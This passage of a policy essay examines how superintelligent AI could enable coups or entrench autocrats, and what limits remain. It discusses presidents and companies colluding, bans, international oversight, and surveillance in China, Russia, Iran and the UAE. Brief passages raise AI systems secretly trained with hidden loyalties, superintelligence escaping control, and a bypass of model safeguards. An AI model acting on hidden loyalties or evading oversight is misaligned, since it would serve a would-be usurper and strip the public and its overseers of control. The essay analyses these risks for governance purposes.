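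Ranking heads of government first is therefore reasonable, but nonplus worries more about a president and a company acting together than about a company acting alone, and the president and AI companies are already working closely in Washington. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, reports that Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment on safety at a White House lunch on 29 September 2026. The commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or punish anyone. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that the White House has also launched a "Super Intelligence Force" to carry out an accord with six leading developers. Under that plan, the director of national intelligence may let the industry set up its own body for safety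 standards.

None of this is evidence of a plot. Governments have good reasons to talk to companies that build dangerous technology, and voluntary standards are common in other industries. But if a president and a company did make a corrupt bargain, the lack of an outside inspector would make it easier to hide.

### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Some critics think talk of superintelligence is mainly good for business. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) objects to technology leaders who present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep the public safe from it. This story attracts investors and suggests that governments should trust the few companies that tell it.

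rahulxyz (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, goes further and advises readers to ignore everything AI companies say about risk. In 2023 their chief executives signed a statement about the danger of extinction, but they then sped up. In September 2026 they called for a slowdown and went on releasing stronger models. American voters are more trusting. Hashim and colleagues cite a poll in which 60% thought AI executives were telling the truth about real dangers.

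The companies' motives are a good reason to distrust their forecasts. Davidson and colleagues rely partly on these forecasts, citing the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for the view that AI could surpass human experts within about a decade. They also cite a 2023 survey of researchers whose median dates ranged from 2047 to 2116, depending on how the question defined the achievement. But those researchers answered before AI began to lead much of the work of building its successors.

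The coup argument is unflattering to AI companies, because Davidson and colleagues list their chief executives among the most likely plotters and want outsiders to audit the companies' models. Even if a chief executive is insincere when he warns about his product, the product may still be dangerous. If companies call a technology dangerous and speed up its development anyway, that is a reason for somebody else to set the rules. O'Sullivan's objection is strongest against the conclusion that the public should trust a few good companies, which would concentrate power in the way Davidson and colleagues fear.

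### Keeping democracies ahead

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that a coalition of democracies should gain a clear lead in powerful AI, partly by keeping advanced chips from its adversaries. The coalition could then offer to share the benefits with countries that supported it. This plan addresses one of nonplus's two largest routes, because an autocracy that stays behind cannot use superintelligence to dominate everyone else.

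A lead over foreign autocrats does not restrain a democracy's own leader, and may tempt him to stage a coup. Davidson and colleagues point out that whoever staged a coup in the leading country could go on to control the rest of the world. A larger lead therefore gives him more to gain. Racing for that lead also leaves less time to test military AI or agree on whom it should obey.

Amodei has since become more cautious about speed. In September 2026 he wrote that companies must slow down how fast they improve their models, in a passage that rahulxyz quotes. He had become convinced that AI was advancing much faster because it was helping to build the next generation. This is compatible with his earlier position if the democracies' lead is long enough for them to give some of it up, but nobody knows whether it is. Trump rejected the companies' calls to slow down, writing that month, "WHOEVER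 WINS AI, WINS!" Putin had told Russian schoolchildren much the same in 2017.

### Banning superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would ban superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The bill has not become law.

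If a ban worked everywhere, it would have one large advantage over the other remedies, because nobody could use superintelligence for a coup and no superintelligence could escape control. Bensinger and colleagues, who fear the escape most, also call for an aggressive policy response.

But an American law would not bind other countries. If the United States stopped and a capable autocracy continued, the ban would make nonplus's autocratic route more likely. Supporters would need a treaty and a way to check what was happening in other countries' data centres.

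A ban would also be hard to enforce at home if the president broke it. The president appoints the people who enforce federal law, so if he secretly kept a programme going in the military, the new department would have to investigate its own boss. Public anger at AI could even help such a leader win office, and a president elected to shut down the companies' AI would be well placed to keep the best of it for himself. Puel (2026) warns in *Le populisme IA et la spirale hyperautoritaire* that this anger could bring to power people who would then use AI as an instrument of absolute domination.

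### International principles

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants countries to agree that humans must always remain in control of AI. He plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to broker a global deal (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). His office set out four themes for the deal in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026): human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. He made the case to parliament on 30 November and said attackers had used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions the week before, according to AFP's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026).

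An agreement between countries could reduce the pressure to race, which neither a national ban nor a lead for one side can do. Such an agreement has some support. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Testing could also help find hidden loyalties, if testers looked for them and companies gave the testers enough access.

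Burnham's central principle leaves open which humans should be in control, so a president who alone commanded a loyal army of robots would fully satisfy it. To protect people from their own rulers, the agreement would have to require shared control, for example between a president, a legislature and the courts, and many of the governments it needs would never sign that. Independent checks could provide some of the same protection, but only if the inspected government could not choose its inspectors or send them away.

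### Rules on what AI may do for officials

Davidson and colleagues propose rules to prevent coups. They say AI companies should train their systems to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, and should write the same limits into contracts with governments. Systems that do AI research should refuse to insert hidden loyalties or bypass security. Independent groups should audit the models, and several organisations should have access to the most capable ones, so that no chief executive or president has sole access.

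For governments, they suggest that AI must not serve one party's interests, that armies should buy AI from several suppliers, and that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. The last rule matters most for the robots in their example. If different commanders each controlled some of them, a president would again have to persuade people who could refuse.

These rules would let an army use AI and a democracy stay ahead, so they would sacrifice less than a ban. They also make sense to people who doubt that superintelligence is coming. Steckler thinks that badly controlled military AI is already a serious danger, and that many measures against it would also help in more extreme scenarios. Rules about who may give an order, and what a machine does with an illegal one, are examples of such measures.

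The strongest objection to these rules is that the leader they are meant to restrain may be able to abolish them. Davidson and colleagues admit this, but reply that some safeguards need more than one person's consent to remove, that others would be harder to scrap if they were efficient, imposed little burden and had good arguments behind them, and that a leader may never consider a coup if he sees no easy opportunity. The reply is partly convincing, since some people may try to seize power only if it looks easy. But a company that writes limits into its contracts can lose the customer, as Anthropic did, and a president with a friendly legislature can change the law that his AI follows.

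Davidson and colleagues say these rules must be in place before AI can meaningfully help with a coup. Until then, a president still needs many people and has less to lose by accepting limits. He may even want limits, because he cannot be sure that he, rather than an opponent, will be in office when AI can provide that help.

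## Why AI might still leave a ruler dependent on people

Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could take over the work of the people a ruler needs. Several political scientists who study dictatorships doubt that this would completely end his dependence on people.

Autocrats face a trade-off between loyalty and competence. They need generals, police chiefs, censors and spies, but the better these people are at their jobs, the more they threaten the ruler. A popular general who wins wars is also well placed to stage a coup. Autocrats have therefore often promoted mediocre people and ended up with states that govern badly and can't handle a crisis.

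*Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) describes two ways AI might ease this trade-off. A ruler could use it to watch his officials so closely that he can risk appointing able ones, or he could have it do their work, so that no officials are left to betray him.

Closer monitoring of officials would matter in democracies too. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, warns that AI tools can merge records about officials that used to be kept in separate systems, which makes it easier to find and punish those a leader considers disloyal.

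### What rulers have tried and said

China has tried using AI to watch its own officials. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Communist Party's discipline bodies built an anti-corruption system that its researchers called "Zero Trust". It searched more than 150 protected databases for signs such as a sudden rise in an official's savings or a friend's bid for a government contract. It then estimated how likely corruption was and alerted the authorities if the estimate passed a set threshold.

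Gunitsky writes that Zero Trust, a Chinese AI system for detecting corruption, probably worked too well for local governments, which began rolling it back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. But according to the original newspaper report, Stephen Chen's *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off* (2019), the system ran in only 30 counties and cities, about 1% of the country. Most were poor and remote, and one researcher said they were chosen to avoid large-scale resistance from bureaucrats. From 2012 the system caught 8,721 government employees, most of whom kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment.

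Over the same period, China disciplined an estimated 1.4 million party members and government employees. If 1% of those cases were in the 30 places, they would have had about 14,000, so catching 8,721 is not extraordinary.

Three local governments in Hunan province had switched the system off by the time of the report. None of them answered Chen's questions, so their reasons are uncertain. One unnamed researcher suggested that they "may not feel quite comfortable with the new technology". An official elsewhere in the province, whose agency still used it, said it was under "enormous pressure". This account comes from a press report with mostly unnamed sources, but officials would plausibly resist a machine that reads their bank records.

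They delayed AI anti-corruption tools but did not stop them. *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive* (Kam, 2025) describes a continuing campaign that uses DeepSeek and other tools. China has since issued guidelines on using AI against corruption in public bidding, according to The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding*. In January 2025, investigators in Zhejiang province detained an administrator of state assets after AI flagged several tenders.

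The Russian evidence consists of remarks. In March 2022 Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor at the television station Channel One, ran onto the set of the evening news with an anti-war sign. In October 2024 Margarita Simonyan, the head of the state network RT, said that some of RT's presenters do not exist. Gunitsky quotes her as saying that "these anchors don't need a salary or insurance" and that the police won't arrest them or search their homes. He adds that they won't protest on air either, but she doesn't say so in the words he quotes. RT broadcasts mainly to foreigners, so she may have been thinking of foreign police.

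Gunitsky also quotes Russia's digital development minister, who told a Moscow forum in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials, "maybe slightly more". Both Russian quotations are second-hand. The minister was describing a possibility, and a technology minister has reasons to exaggerate what technology can do.

In April 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of government sectors, services and operations would move to "agentic" AI within two years. He said this kind of AI could carry out a series of steps "without human intervention". The government will assess ministers partly on how quickly they adopt it, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*.

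This is an official record of the government's intentions, and the same office published a review of the project's progress in May. But the government's stated reasons are cost, speed and better services, and it plans to train federal employees and does not mention dismissing them. It is also unclear what counts as half. A ministry might qualify by having AI renew licences while people still make every important decision.

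### A few engineers and a foreign supplier

In *The AI Autocrat*, Gunitsky and Schneier (2026) argue that a ruler who automates his officials' work comes to depend on the engineers who run the AI systems. They call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman emperors' bodyguards, who eventually sold the throne. Engineers can change which threats the software flags and how it presents them, and the ruler understands too little of their work to notice.

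Gunitsky illustrates this with the 2023 mutiny in which Yevgeny Prigozhin sent his mercenaries towards Moscow. Putin relied on his security services to tell him what was happening. In a future mutiny, engineers who had made a deal with the challenger could delay warnings by a few hours and blame a fault.

When many programmers fled Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, the government offered tech workers subsidised mortgages and deferments from conscription, and exempted their firms from taxes. It later excused tech workers from mobilisation too. These concessions are good evidence that the state needs programmers, but they do little to show that it fears a plot by them, since banks and factories also need programmers.

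Most autocracies cannot build the best AI and have to rent it. The Emirates' largest AI project is a data centre in Abu Dhabi that the American companies OpenAI and Oracle will operate. Gunitsky argues that the United States could withdraw such a service, and cites an export order from June 2026 that barred all foreigners from Anthropic's two most advanced models.

Anthropic received the order on 12 June (not 21 June, as stated earlier), and a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company therefore disabled both models for every customer. The government lifted the order on 30 June after a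 review of its security concerns, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day.

Anthropic understood that US officials were worried about a way to bypass the safeguards on Fable 5, one of the two models. The company's other models kept working, so a government with a fallback could have got through those 18 days with worse software. But a ruler whose police depended on one of the two models would have lost access overnight because of a dispute that had nothing to do with him.

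A ruler could protect himself by downloading an open-weight model, which no supplier can switch off, but it would be some months behind the best models and he would still need chips. Even in China, which has its own AI companies, the Communist Party hires corporations to monitor public opinion online, according to an article in the Journal of Democracy.

Rulers have sometimes preferred to depend on foreigners. Byzantine emperors employed the Varangian Guard, and in 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid American Erik Prince's company half a billion dollars for a battalion of foreign soldiers to put down revolts. Foreign soldiers rarely have a local following that would help them take the throne. An American AI company is also unlikely to take an emir's throne for itself, though its own government might give it orders.

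Superintelligence would weaken the engineers' position, because it could maintain and retrain itself. Gunitsky says only that AI needs engineers "for the foreseeable future", and mentions a prominent researcher who expects AI to run itself soon. But a ruler who cannot check an engineer's work could not check a superintelligence's either. He would have to trust whoever trained it, and they might have secretly made it loyal to someone else. Having a second system inspect the first would help only if different people had built it.

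A ruler can bribe, guard or threaten a few engineers more easily than a whole civil service, though a small group can also conspire more easily.

### Someone still has to make the arrest

Even with perfectly reliable surveillance, a ruler learns only where to send his police. Lian (2026) writes in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that "seeing is not enforcing." The people who enforce his orders can shirk, defect or disobey.

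The cameras Iran uses to enforce its headscarf law did not stop millions of people from joining protests in all 31 provinces in January 2026. According to *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026), the government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. The government may have used foreign fighters because it doubted its own forces, or only because it needed more men, but either way it needed people who were willing to shoot.

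China's surveillance also relies on people. Carrozza and colleagues describe a dense network of neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations that is much older than the cameras. A foreign government can buy Chinese surveillance equipment but not that network. Carrozza and colleagues still think such sales could do the most harm in countries that are only partly democratic, because ready-made systems let a government skip decades of work.

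AI can reduce the number of police a ruler needs, and Chinese police departments hired fewer officers after buying face recognition. It can also make shirking harder. Chen reported that a system in Guizhou province tracked every police officer's movements. An officer who quietly fails to visit a suspect would leave a record. Such tracking should work against one lazy or sympathetic officer, but if a whole unit refuses, the ruler has to find another unit to punish it.

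Superintelligence alone would not end a ruler's dependence on people, because software cannot physically force anyone out of a house. It could help a ruler choose the most obedient officers and avoid relying on the rest, so a small loyal force might be enough. Robots would remove the need for officers more directly. *Democracy Dies in Data Centers*, an article from Georgetown University, warns that AI could automate violence as well as surveillance.

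This reason for doubt seems the most vulnerable to better technology, but also the slowest to disappear. A ruler can copy software in minutes, but he would have to build, power and repair every robot, and he would need a great many of them to face protests in 31 provinces at once.

### Rulers who hear what they want to hear

Leaders in democracies learn from votes and open criticism when a policy is failing. Autocrats have had to rely on informers, petitions and secret opinion surveys, so software meant to measure public opinion appeals to them. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue in *Spirals of Delusion* that it can leave them worse informed, and that AI can undermine autocrats by "reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies" (quoted in MediaPost, *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized*).

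Suppose 40% of people in a province oppose a new tax, but only one opponent in ten dares to complain online. Software that counts complaints would measure opposition at 4%. The ruler arrests some of the complainers, and then only one opponent in twenty does. The software now measures 2%, so the arrests seem to have worked, although 40% of the province still opposes the tax.

A study of the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" found a similar problem in Chinese censorship data. The more censorship and repression there had been, the less accurately AI censored. Its accuracy fell further in crises, when people revealed what they thought, and more data did not easily fix this, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). The study tested censorship software, not the advice leaders receive, so it supports the claim about bad data better than the claim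 about bad decisions.

Officials also distort the data. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect them to hide unrest when their superiors want stability and to exaggerate threats when their superiors want vigilance. In 2022, local officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' Covid health codes red to stop them from travelling to protest over a banking scandal. Anybody in Beijing who relied on those codes would have mistaken angry bank customers for a health risk. In the Emirates, superiors will assess ministers on how fast they adopt AI, which gives the ministers a reason to report that it is going well.

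A superintelligence could correct many of these errors. Zero Trust already compared records from different sources, and could use satellite images to check whether an official had stolen the money for a village road. A more capable system could compare complaints with travel, shopping and private messages to estimate how many people were keeping quiet. It would still be hard to predict what people will do once they see others protesting, because they may not know in advance.

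The ruler would also have to want the truth. If he retrains his system whenever it reports bad news, he will end up with one that reports what he wants to hear. A sensible ruler would avoid this, but many sensible rulers have failed to ask their human advisers for honest answers.

A robot army would also make a ruler's mistakes less dangerous to him. A ruler who depends on taxpayers and soldiers may lose power if he misjudges their anger. If he no longer needed them, he could misjudge it badly and stay in power while the people he governs suffered for it.

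### False alarms and missed organisers

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that a ruler who uses software to look for future troublemakers faces a "calibration dilemma", because no threshold for flagging people is safe. If it is low, police harass and anger innocent people, and if it is high, real opponents escape.

Suppose 1,000 people in a region of 10 million are organising protests. With a low threshold, the software catches 90% of the organisers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. That is 900 organisers and about 100,000 innocent people, so less than 1% of the people it flags are organisers. With a high threshold, it wrongly flags only 0.01% of innocent people, or about 1,000, but it misses half of the organisers.

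If two officers spend two hours on each flagged person, the low threshold would keep about 10,000 officers busy for a 40-hour week, and the high threshold about 150.

A second check can improve on both. Suppose the police start with the low threshold, then investigate everyone it flags using different evidence. If this second check keeps 90% of the organisers and wrongly keeps 1% of the innocent people, the results are much better than those of the high threshold:

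| Method | Organisers caught | Organisers missed | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 900 | 100 | About 100,000 |
| High threshold | 500 | 500 | About 1,000 |
| Low threshold, then a second check | 810 | 190 | About 1,000 |

A second check only helps if its errors differ from those of the first. If both rely on the same phone records, a person who looks suspicious in one will probably look suspicious in the other. Good second checks have also needed many people, but AI could make them possible with few.

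The dilemma also assumes that harming innocent people hurts a ruler. In Xinjiang the authorities held as many as a million people in camps, so they evidently tolerated many false alarms. Some errors may help a ruler, because people who don't know what triggers an alarm will avoid anything that might. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that fear of surveillance makes people censor themselves, but think the effect fades once people see the system fail.

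Their main example of the dilemma is China's health codes, which decided who could travel or enter public places. Wrong codes sent people into quarantine without a clear explanation. After protests in November 2022, the government abruptly relaxed its Covid rules on 7 December, a swing they call "threshold whiplash". But the protesters had lived with lockdowns for nearly three years and would probably have been angry even if every code had been correct.

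Better AI could in principle remove the dilemma by missing fewer organisers and wrongly flagging fewer innocent people. Anastasopoulos and Lian say it cannot, because organisers are rare and more computing does not change that. Their claim is too strong, because the number of false alarms also depends on the error rates, and nothing in mathematics stops both kinds of error from falling. In a country of ten million people with 1,000 organisers, a superintelligence that caught 99% of the organisers and wrongly flagged one innocent person in a million would find 990 organisers and flag about ten innocent people, an error a ruler could tolerate.

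One of the better arguments that a ruler with AI would still depend on people is that people adapt. They invent slang, leave their phones at home and meet in person, so software trained on their past behaviour goes out of date. Opponents may also have their own AI. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships*, the political scientist Molly Roberts says she expects AI to help both organisers and governments, as social media did. But a ruler with superintelligence should usually beat opponents who have only older models.

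Even a perfect list of organisers would not prevent a spontaneous protest. China's surveillance system, built to identify individuals, struggled with such crowds in 2022. A superintelligence might predict a spontaneous protest, but the ruler would still have to give way or send people or machines to disperse it.
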